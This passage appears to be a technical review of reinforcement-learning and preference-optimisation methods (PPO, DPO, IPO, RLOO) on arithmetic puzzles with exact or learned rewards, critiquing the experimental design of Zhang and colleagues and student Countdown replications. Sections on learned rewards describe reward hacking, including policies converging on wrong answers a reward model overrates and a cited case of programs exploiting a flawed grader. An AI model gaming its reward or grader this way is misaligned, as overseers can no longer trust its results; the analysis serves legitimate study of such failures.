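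Both examples require a label that contradicts the true reward. A correct program never produces such a label, so exact labels remove these failures without pessimism or more data.

### Flexible policies and better coverage

The reversal in the example of Gopalan and colleagues disappears with a more flexible policy. If each of the three responses has its own parameter, and the uneven counts and exact labels are kept, IPO's optimum ranks the responses correctly, and its average reward at β = 1 is 1.23 instead of 0.93. DPO moves towards the best response without limit. With Bradley–Terry labels, DPO would recover the exact solution of the penalised problem for any counts, as long as the pairs connect all three responses.

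Gopalan and colleagues propose another remedy for cases where the policy cannot be made more expressive. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. On the three-response problem, it reaches θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20 under both sets of counts. This θ matches the penalised optimum given by their large-β approximation. The exact optimum at β = 1 is twice as far out, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only half the distance.

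Making the policy more flexible does not help with a response that is missing from the data. It can even make things worse, because a more flexible policy has more ways to fit the recorded pairs while behaving arbitrarily on other responses. Flexibility also doesn't give DPO a finite optimum on exact labels, and it removes the conflicts that would otherwise have produced one. Early stopping, soft labels or a different loss can address the lack of a finite optimum, but adding more pairs with the same kind of label cannot.

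Better coverage fixes the problem of the missing response. Suppose the reference policy in Xu and colleagues' example sometimes produced the third response, and the data included one more pair, in which the first response beat the third. These two changes would rule out the policy that puts probability 0.9 on the third response. A program can easily supply the label for the added pair. Choosing which responses to include is harder, because a real prompt has far too many to compare, and the ones that matter are those that training will make more likely. The sample-size theory discussed later covers how many pairs this takes.

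PPO with an exact reward partly avoids this problem, because a response that becomes more likely is also more likely to be sampled and scored. But PPO has its own coverage problem, because it can't learn that a response is better until it has sampled and scored it. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the starting policy, 1,000 samples from that policy will miss it 37% of the time.

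## A number puzzle with a known answer: the task and the PPO results

In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, published in March 2024, Zhang, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance ran PPO, DPO and IPO on one task with an exact reward. The task is a generalised version of the 24 game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They wanted an inexpensive test that would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the quality of the starting model and its data. This is early work on a very small model, which has the GPT-2 architecture with 124 million parameters and was trained from scratch on puzzles alone. Zhang and colleagues name the model's size as a main limitation.

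### The task and its reward

In an (N,K)-puzzle, the model receives a target K and N whole numbers between 1 and 13. It has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. For example, the prompt "24;2,3,4,6:" means that the model has to make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. The model writes out each step, and a program gives the whole response one of three rewards.

| Response to "24;2,3,4,6:" | Assessment | Reward |
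|---|---|---|
| 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24 | True steps, target reached | 1.0 |
| 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8+3=11 | True steps, target missed | 0.1 |
| 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=22 | A false multiplication | 0.0 |

It matters that the program checks every step. If it read only the last number, a policy could earn full marks by writing "8+3=24".

Zhang and colleagues used three or four numbers and the targets 13, 18, 24, 27 and 34, which makes ten kinds of puzzle. They kept two kinds of medium difficulty, (3,18) and (4,27), out of training and used them as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The in-distribution test uses new prompts from the other eight kinds.

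The OOD test is only mildly out of distribution. Training includes the target 18 with four numbers and the target 27 with three, so only the test's combination of target and number count is new.

The in-distribution test may also be easier than it looks, because some test puzzles may have appeared in training with their numbers in a different order. The eight training kinds allow at most 123,032 different prompts, and only 9,100 if we ignore the order of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues kept the test prompts out of training, but they do not say whether they also excluded reordered versions. Two of the sample prompts they print, "24;4,3,2,7" and "24;3,7,4,2", differ only in order. Any such overlap between training and test puzzles would raise in-distribution accuracy for every method.

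### Two stages of supervised fine-tuning

The first stage of SFT taught the model the required format. The model trained for 20 epochs on 200,000 examples of arithmetic in this format, which did not have to reach a particular target. By the end, 99% of its responses had the right format and correct arithmetic.

In the second stage, the model trained for 10 passes over 300,000 examples that taught it to reach the target. The resulting SFT model solved 43.5% of the in-distribution test and 8.8% of the OOD test. If its arithmetic stayed as good as before, nearly all its failures were valid attempts worth 0.1. The model could already calculate, so reinforcement learning then had to improve its choice of steps. The model's in-distribution success rate also gave reinforcement learning plenty of correct answers to learn from.

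### The reward model and best-of-n

For the runs with a learned reward, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the program's labels. They drew ten different responses from the SFT model for each training prompt and scored them with the program. If all ten had the same reward, they drew another ten. They trained the reward model for 500 steps with 128 prompts per step, and put all the responses to a prompt in the same batch.

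They then tested the reward model with best-of-n sampling from the SFT model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved when the reward model or the exact reward picks the best of n responses.

| Judge | Training prompts, n = 5 | In-distribution test, n = 5 | OOD test, n = 5 | OOD test, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 62.5 | 60 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Exact reward | 64.6 | 61.9 | 14.4 | 26.9 |

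The bottom row is pass@n. Dividing the top row by the bottom one shows how often the reward model picks a correct answer when the samples include one. It does so 97% of the time on the in-distribution test, but on the OOD test only 73% of the time with five samples and 47% with twenty. The extra samples contain more correct answers, but also more wrong answers for the reward model to overrate. Zhang and colleagues give no in-distribution figure for n = 20, so it is unclear whether the reward model would stay as close to pass@n there with more samples.

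The bottom row also shows that the SFT model's success rate varies widely between puzzles. If it had a 43.5% chance on every in-distribution puzzle, five attempts would solve 94% of them. The actual figure is 61.9%, so it must solve some puzzles nearly every time and others hardly ever. On the OOD test, the model gets 73% of the puzzles wrong in all twenty samples.

Zhang and colleagues suggest treating best-of-n accuracy as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach with the same reward model. This seems too strong, because the bound would depend on an arbitrary choice of n. The reward model's best-of-n accuracy on OOD problems rises from 10.5% to 12.7% when n goes from 5 to 20. Reinforcement learning can also produce a model that often gives correct answers the SFT model almost never gave.

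*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides evidence against the bound. Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. PPO reached a higher peak on the true reward than best-of-n did.

### PPO with the exact reward

Zhang and colleagues set β to 0 in their PPO runs, which removes the KL penalty. They argue that the penalty is unnecessary with an exact reward because the learning signal is always accurate. To encourage the policy to keep trying different steps, they added a small bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next token.

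The run used 2.56 million responses, sampled in 500 batches of 5,120. It made ten updates on each batch before sampling the next, for 5,000 updates in all. Accuracy rose steadily on both tests, but Zhang and colleagues show only curves and don't state final accuracies, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

The OOD gain is more interesting because PPO had no practice on those two kinds of puzzle. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a much larger model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama trained on a card version of the 24 game. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. On the text version of the game, PPO with a reward from a checker raised OOD accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT instead lowered it to 3.4%. Unlike in the number puzzle, the model could also revise its answers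 after feedback from the checker.

The puzzle experiment gave PPO 2.56 million newly scored responses on top of the SFT data, but it had no run in which SFT continued on a comparable number of new solutions. This omission could considerably weaken the conclusion that PPO generalises where imitation does not.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning with matched amounts of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the average score there from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did less well. SFT came close to GRPO when it used as many correct responses as GRPO had sampled, about 39,000. It equalled GRPO when it used as many responses in total, about 138,000, even though some 98,000 of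 these had wrong final answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong responses still contain useful intermediate steps.

The variety of the examples matters as well as their number. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the same card game and found that SFT models had learned to ignore the card values stated in the prompt. A Llama model trained on the old rule solved none of the puzzles when the prompt said that face cards counted as 5. The model could evidently still do the arithmetic, because it scored 68% when Lin and colleagues stated a changed rule in the prompt but marked the answers by the old one.

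SFT on several card rules, with worked reasoning in the examples, raised the Llama model's success rate to 93% when face cards counted as 5, compared with 87% for GRPO. GRPO still did better on puzzles with five cards, 37% to 23%. The worked reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the game with reinforcement learning, so their SFT result still depended on reinforcement learning.

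In the puzzle experiment, training against the exact reward helped on the two unseen kinds of puzzle, but more or better-chosen examples might have helped just as much.

### PPO with the learned reward

When the reward came from the reward model instead of the program, PPO improved accuracy for about 2,500 steps. Accuracy then declined until the policy was worse than the SFT model it had started from.

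Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2022, but their "true" reward was a neural network. The puzzle makes the diagnosis firmer because a program can verify that the later answers are wrong. The fall is also easy to explain at β = 0, because the best policy for the objective gives whichever response the reward model scores highest, and nothing in the objective corrects the policy if that response is wrong.

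The reward model's 97% success on familiar puzzles is compatible with this decline, because best-of-5 tests it only on responses that the SFT model already gives. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, log n − (n − 1)/n, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is only 0.81 for n = 5. PPO without a penalty can move much further from the original policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and best-of-5 could not have revealed errors on those. A reward model can therefore fail on new puzzles, as in the OOD columns of the table, or on new kinds of answer to familiar puzzles.

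#### The hacked samples

In one run, Zhang and colleagues used neither the KL penalty nor a replacement for it, and accuracy soon fell to zero. They print several samples from this run, with the reward model's score for each. Four of the samples below are wrong, and the last is correct.

| Prompt | Response | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| 24;3,3,7,6 | 6×3=18, 7−3=4, 18+4=22 | 3.28 |
| 24;4,3,2,7 | 7−4=3, 3+3=6, 2×6=12 | 3.49 |
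| 24;3,7,4,2 | 3×7=21, 4−2=2, 21+2=23 | 4.20 |
| 18;5,2,4,8 | 8/4=2, 5×2=10, 2×10=20 | 1.42 |
| 24;2,2,7,7 | 7−2=5, 7+5=12, 2×12=24 | 6.03 |

All the arithmetic is correct, and each of the four failed puzzles has a solution. One solution to the first is 7×3=21, 6−3=3 and 21+3=24. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reward model separates right from wrong answers much less clearly than the exact reward does. They report that late in training, the policy tended to converge on wrong responses with moderate or high scores.

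The samples alone are weak evidence of reward hacking. Reward-model scores are comparable only within a prompt, and each sample comes from a different prompt, so the table doesn't show a wrong answer scoring higher than a correct one on the same puzzle. The correct answer also has the highest score of the five. The collapse in accuracy is better evidence, because it happened while PPO was training the policy to raise the reward model's score.

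Zhang and colleagues also print an exact reward of 0.0 beside all four wrong answers, although by their own definition a valid attempt that misses the target earns 0.1. They don't explain the inconsistency. Perhaps the log recorded only whether the answer was right, which would be harmless. But if the training labels also had only two levels, they didn't match the definition, and the reward model never learned to score a valid attempt above false arithmetic.

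#### Other differences between the two PPO runs

The two runs should ideally differ only in the source of the reward. Zhang and colleagues also changed several settings.

| Setting | Exact reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Clip range ε | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Updates per batch of samples | 10 | 88 |

The discount factor reduces a token's credit for later rewards. For a token 20 places before the end of a response, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.82 with the first setting and 0.23 with the second. This could matter on a puzzle where the first step often decides whether the target is still reachable. The larger batches also mean that the policy generated new responses only about 57 times instead of 500, if both runs used 2.56 million responses.

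These differences make it hard to compare the heights of the two curves. They are less likely to explain the fall, since a smaller learning rate and a tighter clip both make the policy change more slowly. A run with the exact reward and the second set of settings would have separated the effect of the settings from that of the reward, but Zhang and colleagues report none. PPO's results on code, discussed later, also depend heavily on such settings.

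### Why the KL penalty did not help

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the policy from straying too far by using a KL penalty with the learned reward, but found no useful setting. A strong penalty stopped the policy from learning, and a weak one let accuracy fall. They do not say which values of β they tried.

They present β = 0 as a departure from earlier studies, but Gao and colleagues had already used it in all their PPO experiments except those on the penalty itself. In the penalty experiments, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not there was a penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds for the puzzle, a KL penalty could at best keep the policy near its peak at around 2,500 steps. Stopping training there would work as well, but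 finding the peak requires some access to the true reward.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the same difficulty when training on programming tasks with a flawed grader, which accepted any program whose own test function ran without an error. Without regularisation, up to 49.8% of responses exploited the flaw while giving a wrong solution. A stronger KL penalty stopped the exploit, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

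Another remedy is to change the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) say the KL penalty is central to limiting reward hacking with an ordinary reward model, but too restrictive for some good policies that lie far from the data. Working on summaries of online posts, they retrained the reward model to give lower scores to responses it might overrate. Best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 32.0% to 39.2%, and PPO could then learn a good policy without a KL penalty. KL penalties may still be useful with ordinary learned rewards, since their failure on the puzzle may be due to this task, this small model or the values of β that Zhang and colleagues tried.

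Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent projects have also dropped the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. They add that dropping it when using a reward model risks reward hacking.

### The top-p rule

Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a rule based on top-p sampling. At each point in a response, the SFT model's top-p vocabulary is the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which they set to 0.95. If any token in a response falls outside this set, the reward for the whole response becomes −40, far below the reward-model scores in the samples above.

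Suppose the SFT model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. The first three add up to 0.96, so they are allowed and the fourth is forbidden. The policy can then shift probability among the allowed tokens without penalty, for example by raising the third from 0.06 to 0.99. A KL penalty applies to any such shift, and with β = 0.05 it would subtract about 0.14 points of reward each time the policy wrote that third token.

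The rule can be severe at the start, when a token drawn from the SFT model has up to a 5% chance of being forbidden. A response of 20 tokens could then have up to a 64% chance of containing at least one forbidden token. The actual chance was probably much lower, because many tokens, such as the digits after an equals sign, are nearly certain.

Zhang and colleagues list the rule among the settings for PPO with the reward model, so the run that peaked at about 2,500 steps apparently used it. Without the rule or a KL penalty, accuracy dropped quickly to zero. The rule thus seems to have delayed the decline without preventing it.

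One likely reason is that a wrong answer can consist entirely of likely tokens. The SFT model fails on more than half of the in-distribution puzzles, and most of its failures are probably ordinary sums that miss the target. The rule cannot exclude these sums. If the reward model overrates even a few, PPO can make them much more common.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) develop the same idea in a later method, described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They argue that the right strength for a KL penalty is hard to find because the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, which is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable. They sorted responses by whether every token was plausible given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the true reward on 75.91% of comparisons when the responses passed this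 test and on 58.10% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%.

Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, trains the value network to predict the lowest possible return after an implausible token and leaves its other targets unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' rule instead replaces the reward for the entire response and uses the SFT model to determine which tokens are allowed. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the true reward kept rising under BSPO with all three sizes of reward model, but eventually fell under most of the other methods, including PPO without a penalty. Those experiments used chat prompts and a 7-billion-parameter policy, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, so it is unclear whether BSPO would have prevented the fall on the puzzle.

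## The same puzzle with DPO and IPO, and how fair the comparison is

Zhang and colleagues also trained DPO and IPO on the puzzle, starting from the same SFT model as in their PPO runs and using the same program to tell right answers from wrong ones. DPO never beat the SFT model on the OOD test, while PPO with the exact reward improved steadily. This difference may not be due to the algorithms alone, because PPO also had many more scored answers, more updates and a learning rate 20 times as high.

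### Building the pairs

The SFT model generated responses at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Any response that scored below 1.0 became a rejected answer. The chosen answer to the same prompt came from the SFT dataset, so it was always correct. This gave 86,000 pairs.

The chosen answers contained little that was new, because they presumably came from the second stage of SFT, where the model had already gone through them ten times. But the model had not memorised them. It still failed on 35% of the training prompts, even with five attempts at each. The design favours DPO and IPO on these puzzles, because the pairs give them a correct solution, whereas PPO can learn from one only if the policy happens to generate it.

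Many puzzles have more than one solution. Suppose the dataset solves "24;2,3,4,6:" with 4+6=10, 10−2=8 and 8×3=24. The preference pair gives no direct credit to 6×4=24, 3−2=1 and 24×1=24, while PPO rewards any correct solution the policy generates. The pairs also cover only a few of the possible mistakes, because there are up to 9,216 ways to write out three steps with four numbers.

Suppose the rejected answer is 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8+3=11. Its first two steps are the same as in the chosen answer, so their probabilities cancel in the margin and the whole update falls on the last step, which contains the mistake. But DPO and IPO lower the probability of every token in that step, including the 11, which is the correct sum. The effect is small at first, because the model is almost certain of its sums and a nearly certain token has almost no gradient. PPO has some protection against this problem.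 Once the policy has written "8+3=", a good value network predicts a reward of about 0.1. Completing the sum correctly gives that same reward, so the advantage is close to zero.

Every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, so a flexible policy can meet all of IPO's targets exactly, which was impossible in the example with three ranked responses. If every wrong answer scored 0, IPO and PPO could in principle reach the same policy, given enough pairs and a β for PPO twice as large as IPO's.

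### The β sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained with each method for two passes over the pairs, using 128 pairs per update and a constant learning rate of 0.0000005. They repeated this with different values of β. DPO needed a large β to stay stable and avoid overfitting on the in-distribution test. Even at its best β, it did no better than the SFT model on the OOD test. IPO's results varied little with β.

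Picking the best of several β values by test accuracy makes a method look better than it is, so DPO's failure on the OOD test is more convincing than a narrow success would have been.

The account of IPO is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write in the text that IPO did better than the SFT model on both tests, but in the caption to the graph of these results they write that neither DPO nor IPO improved generalisation. Perhaps IPO had a small lead on the OOD test that they did not consider meaningful. They plot the accuracies but do not state them in the text or say how many puzzles the test contained. With 1,000 puzzles, an accuracy of 8.8% would have a standard error of 0.9 points, so a small lead could easily be due to chance. IPO's gain on unfamiliar puzzles is best treated as unproven.

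DPO's need for a large β follows partly from the formulas. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares losses like DPO's and IPO's by approximating each with a parabola around a margin of zero. The lowest point of DPO's parabola is at m = 2/β, four times IPO's target of 1/(2β). At small margins, DPO with β = 0.4 should therefore behave much like IPO with β = 0.1. The two differ more as the margin grows. When the margin reaches IPO's target for a given β, IPO's gradient is zero, but DPO's gradient at the same β is still about three quarters of its initial size.

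Zhang and colleagues attribute IPO's steadiness to its stronger regularisation. That may be right, but a policy that met IPO's targets on new puzzles would be very sensitive to β. If the SFT model solves a puzzle 1% of the time, meeting the targets would raise this to 1.6% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 0.1. IPO's flat results suggest that the sweep covered a narrow range, that training stopped well short of the targets, or that the margins learned on the training pairs did not carry over to new puzzles. DPO's instability is some evidence that training was not too short. While margins are small, the two losses push the policy in nearly the same direction, so a schedule long enough to destabilise DPO should also have changed the IPO policy substantially. Measuring the margins on both training and test puzzles would help to distinguish these explanations.

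Sweeping β can also unintentionally change the speed of training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that DPO's initial gradient is proportional to β. With plain gradient descent on a 4-billion-parameter chat model, the policy moved furthest from the reference at β = 0.002. It moved less at 0.01, as expected, but it also moved less at 0.0005, where the weaker regularisation should have allowed more movement. IPO's initial gradient is instead proportional to 1/β. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients, which hides most of this effect at DPO's usual β values of 0.01 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues used a version of Adam for PPO but do not name the optimiser for DPO and IPO.

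Other experiments have found IPO less robust. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that it was particularly sensitive to β in models that match images with text. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models on fresh samples with β between 0.1 and 10. DPO and IPO did about equally well at small β, but IPO's score fell much faster as β grew. At β = 10, IPO's target margin is only 0.05, which keeps the policy very close to the reference. IPO's robustness on the puzzle may therefore hold only for the β values that Zhang and colleagues tried.

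### Samples, updates and learning rates

| | PPO, exact reward | DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scored by the program | 2,560,000 | About 152,000 (estimate) |
| Training data | 2,560,000 responses, used once each | 86,000 pairs, used twice each |
| Source of responses | The current policy | The SFT model and the SFT dataset |
| Updates | 5,000 | About 1,340 |
| Responses per update | 512 | 256 |
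| Learning rate | 0.00001, falling to about 36% of that | 0.0000005 throughout |
| Pull towards the SFT model | None | Set by β |

The estimate of 152,000 assumes that the SFT model failed 56.5% of the time on training prompts, as it did on the in-distribution test. If so, PPO used about 17 times as many scored responses. PPO's responses also showed the policy's current mistakes, not just those of the SFT model.

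The learning rates widen the gap. Adam scales its steps so that each parameter moves by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so the sum of the learning rates over a run gives a crude limit on how far a parameter can travel. That sum is 0.032 for PPO with the exact reward and 0.00067 for DPO and IPO, about 47 times smaller. A higher learning rate might have helped DPO or made it overfit sooner, but Zhang and colleagues report no runs that test this.

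An untuned learning rate can account for an apparent advantage. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found that training on prompts of medium difficulty raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 0.8 to 1.7 points. But ordinary GRPO came within half a point of these gains when they doubled its initial learning rate.

In their main experiment, which method did better depended on what the comparison held equal. They tested a reward that scores each part of a solution by sampling several continuations from it. After equal numbers of updates, a model trained with this reward was 1.5 points ahead of one trained with ordinary GRPO, but the continuations made up 91% of the text it generated. When both methods could generate the same amount of text, the new reward was 14.3 points behind, and with equal training time it was 7.8 points behind. On the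 puzzle, Zhang and colleagues did not equalise updates or samples, and they do not report each run's computing time.

PPO ran without a KL penalty, so it could also move much further from the SFT model than DPO could with a large β. It would be more useful to compare the policies' accuracy at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Setting β to zero for DPO would not make the comparison fairer, because the loss would then be constant and the policy would learn nothing.

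#### Repeated runs and model size

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference between DPO and IPO is luck. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows that repeated runs need checking too. At first, three DPO runs with different random seeds all scored exactly 51.18% on school mathematics problems, because the program that ordered the data was ignoring the seed. After Li fixed this, three new runs averaged 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points.

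Li also compared 20 preference losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. IPO scored 2.6 points higher than DPO on average, but the difference (p = 0.06) was far from significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the separate set of three runs after the repair, IPO led by 3.2 points and the runs varied less. Both methods used β = 0.1, which restrains the policy more under IPO, so even a reliable lead might reflect the choice of β.

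The rankings changed with model size. With 0.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO and IPO. With 1.5 billion, it scored 58.0%, against 49.1% for DPO and 52.2% for IPO. With 7 billion, DPO beat IPO by 2.5 points, in runs that trained only a small set of added parameters. The puzzle model is smaller than any of these, so the ranking of PPO, DPO and IPO on the puzzle may well not hold for larger models.

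### Which comparisons hold up

The comparison between PPO with exact rewards and PPO with learned rewards is the cleanest because both use the same algorithm and SFT model, even though their settings differ in the ways described earlier.

The comparison of IPO with DPO is also fairly well controlled. Both used the same starting model, pairs, number of updates and learning rate, and Zhang and colleagues varied β for both. The results are reasonable evidence that IPO was easier to tune on these pairs, but weaker evidence that its best result was better than DPO's, because Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the runs and the single learning rate may have suited one loss more than the other.

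The PPO runs differed from the DPO and IPO runs in the amount of data, its source, the learning rate and the regularisation, as well as the algorithm. The result shows that PPO could use the checker to improve on unfamiliar puzzles, and that DPO with 86,000 stored pairs did not improve on them. With so many other differences, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the DPO loss.

### A matched design

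A better experiment would start every run from the same SFT model and allow each the same number of calls to the checking program. Under PPO's existing budget, each run could have 500 rounds, with ten responses to each of 512 prompts per round. PPO would train on all the responses. DPO and IPO would train on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt, as judged by the program. Prompts that yielded no such pair would still count against the budget.

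Additional runs could then separate the effects of the data.

| Run | Responses | Compared with the run above |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.56 million from the current policy | |
| DPO and IPO, fresh pairs | 2.56 million from the current policy | Changes the learning method |
| DPO and IPO, large fixed set | 2.56 million from the SFT model | Removes fresh samples |
| DPO and IPO, original set | The 86,000 pairs | Reduces the data and takes chosen answers from the SFT dataset |

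If DPO matched PPO when trained on fresh pairs but fell short on the large fixed set, it probably failed originally because it lacked fresh samples. If it did just as well on the large fixed set, the original dataset was probably too small or badly composed. In another setting, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls a comparison unfair when DPO and IPO learn only from offline data and the competing method also learns online, and it similarly adds a version of DPO that continues to learn online.

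Each method would need its own search over learning rate and β, with an equal number of trial runs. The experimenters should choose the settings on validation puzzles from the eight kinds used in training and leave the OOD test until the end. They should also report computing time, because it can differ between methods even when the number of responses is the same. For example, PPO has to train a value network, unlike DPO and IPO.

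The comparison needs several seeds, and five may be too few. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs per method leave a standard error of about 1.3 points on the difference between two methods. Twenty runs reduce it to 0.6. Giving both methods the same prompts in the same order for each seed could reduce it further. Singh and colleagues paired their runs in this way, with up to 60 seeds, and fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance. The puzzle model is small enough to make this approach practical.

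Calandriello and colleagues had already used much of this design in 2024, though with learned models instead of an exact reward. They trained online versions of DPO and IPO and a policy-gradient method from one SFT model, tuned β separately for each, and repeated the best settings with three seeds. The best β was 0.05 for policy gradient, 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, so any shared value would have handicapped at least one method. The fivefold difference between DPO and IPO is close to the factor of four from the parabola calculation, but the sweep was too coarse to confirm it. The selection was somewhat uneven because they fixed the policy-gradient model first and then chose the other models by how often they beat it.

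Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) set out the same requirements in *DDO-RM*, which proposes another way to train a policy with a reward model. They say a like-for-like test against PPO would need the same reward model, the same prompts and a matched amount of generated text, and that their own comparison with DPO is not such a test.

### Testing each method as people use it

Matching the runs so closely makes DPO generate 2.56 million new responses, which takes away much of what makes DPO and IPO attractive. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as generally more sample-efficient than PPO because it learns from a fixed dataset and avoids sampling, which takes a lot of compute. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO does not depend on how the responses were generated, so it can learn from answers that another model wrote. *Explicit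 Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline methods may keep an advantage for prototypes and projects with few resources, even if online training sometimes gives better results. The comparison is of little use to people working on such projects.

Li makes a similar case for default settings. Li compared 20 losses using each method's published defaults, because practitioners commonly use them and tuning every variant would take too many runs. This is a fair way to find out what someone would get without tuning, but it is less suitable for judging the losses themselves. Also, a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles has no established defaults to test.

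A comparison meant to help someone choose a method should give each method the same amount of whatever is scarce. If each check took an hour of laboratory work, scoring 2.56 million responses would be impractical, and a method that reused a small stored dataset could be the better choice even if PPO did better with unlimited scores. On the puzzle, a check takes a fraction of a second, so anyone able to do the PPO run could also have labelled far more than 86,000 pairs for DPO and IPO.

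## Countdown: student replications from 2025 and 2026

Countdown closely resembles the number puzzle that Zhang and colleagues used. The model gets three or four numbers and a target, and has to write one expression that uses every number exactly once and equals the target. For example, given 44, 19 and 35, it can reach 98 by writing 44+35+19. In 2026, students on Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R, trained the same small model on this task with SFT, IPO and RLOO, which scores each sample against the others for the same prompt. Several published results from these nearly identical experiments.

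### The assignment

The model is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general language model with about half a billion parameters, four times as many as the puzzle model. It writes out its reasoning and then puts its final expression between answer tags. A program gives 1.0 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a tagged answer that is wrong, and 0.0 if it finds no tagged answer. The number puzzle uses the same three values but different criteria for assigning them. The Countdown program does not check the reasoning, and it gives a false sum the same 0.1 as a valid attempt that misses the target.

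The 2025 handout, Stanford CS224R's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, assigned DPO instead of IPO, followed by RLOO. Students had to build the DPO pairs by drawing two responses from their SFT model, labelling them with the program and dropping ties. The 2026 reports describe IPO on a ready-made set of pairs. The course's 2026 project list, *cs224r final projects*, includes many projects that built on this assignment. A popular extension was a curriculum, which controls the order of easy and hard problems during training.

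### One report in detail

In *Preference Optimization and Curriculum RLOO for Countdown Reasoning*, Sarvesh trained a public SFT model with IPO for one pass over the preference pairs at β = 0.1, then trained the resulting model with RLOO. The RLOO stage had 100 updates, each using eight responses to each of 128 prompts, for a total of 102,400 scored responses. Sarvesh tested each model on 50 new prompts with 16 responses per prompt.

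| | SFT | IPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.617 |
| Correct responses | 28.5% | 36.7% | 59.5% |
| Tagged but wrong | 62.1% | 46.9% | 22.3% |
| No answer found | 9.4% | 16.4% | 18.2% |
| Pass@16 | 0.760 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

Missing answers nearly doubled, and most of the increase came from IPO. The reward gives RLOO little incentive to reverse this increase, since replacing every missing answer with a tagged wrong one would have raised RLOO's average reward by only 0.018. Among responses with an answer, the share of correct ones rose from 31% to 44% with IPO and to 73% with RLOO.

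Pass@16 hardly changed. The SFT and RLOO models each solved 38 of the 50 prompts at least once, and the IPO model solved 37. On the prompts that each model solved at least once, 37.5% of the SFT model's responses were correct, compared with 50% for IPO and 78% for RLOO. So nearly all of the gain seems to come from answering correctly more often on problems that the SFT model could already sometimes solve. The results show no sign that RLOO made new problems solvable, although 16 samples are too few to rule it out. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts.

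*Test-Time Selection and Curriculum Learning for RL Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Kaushik and Goyal, 2026) also supports this reading. Kaushik and Goyal drew 16 responses per prompt from their SFT model and kept the one that model gave the highest probability. This solved 56% of the prompts without further training or a checker, while their RLOO model solved 44% with a single sample. The SFT model's probabilities therefore already favoured correct answers, and RLOO may largely have trained the model to produce those answers in one attempt.

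Sarvesh's own pass@1 figures count only the first of the 16 samples, so they are less informative than the shares of correct responses. SFT and IPO both score 0.260 on pass@1, although IPO has a higher share of correct responses than SFT.

### Importance weights and clipping

RLOO assumes that the responses come from the policy it is updating. In practice, one copy of the model often generates the text while another receives the updates, and the two can diverge. The usual correction multiplies each response's update by an importance weight, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

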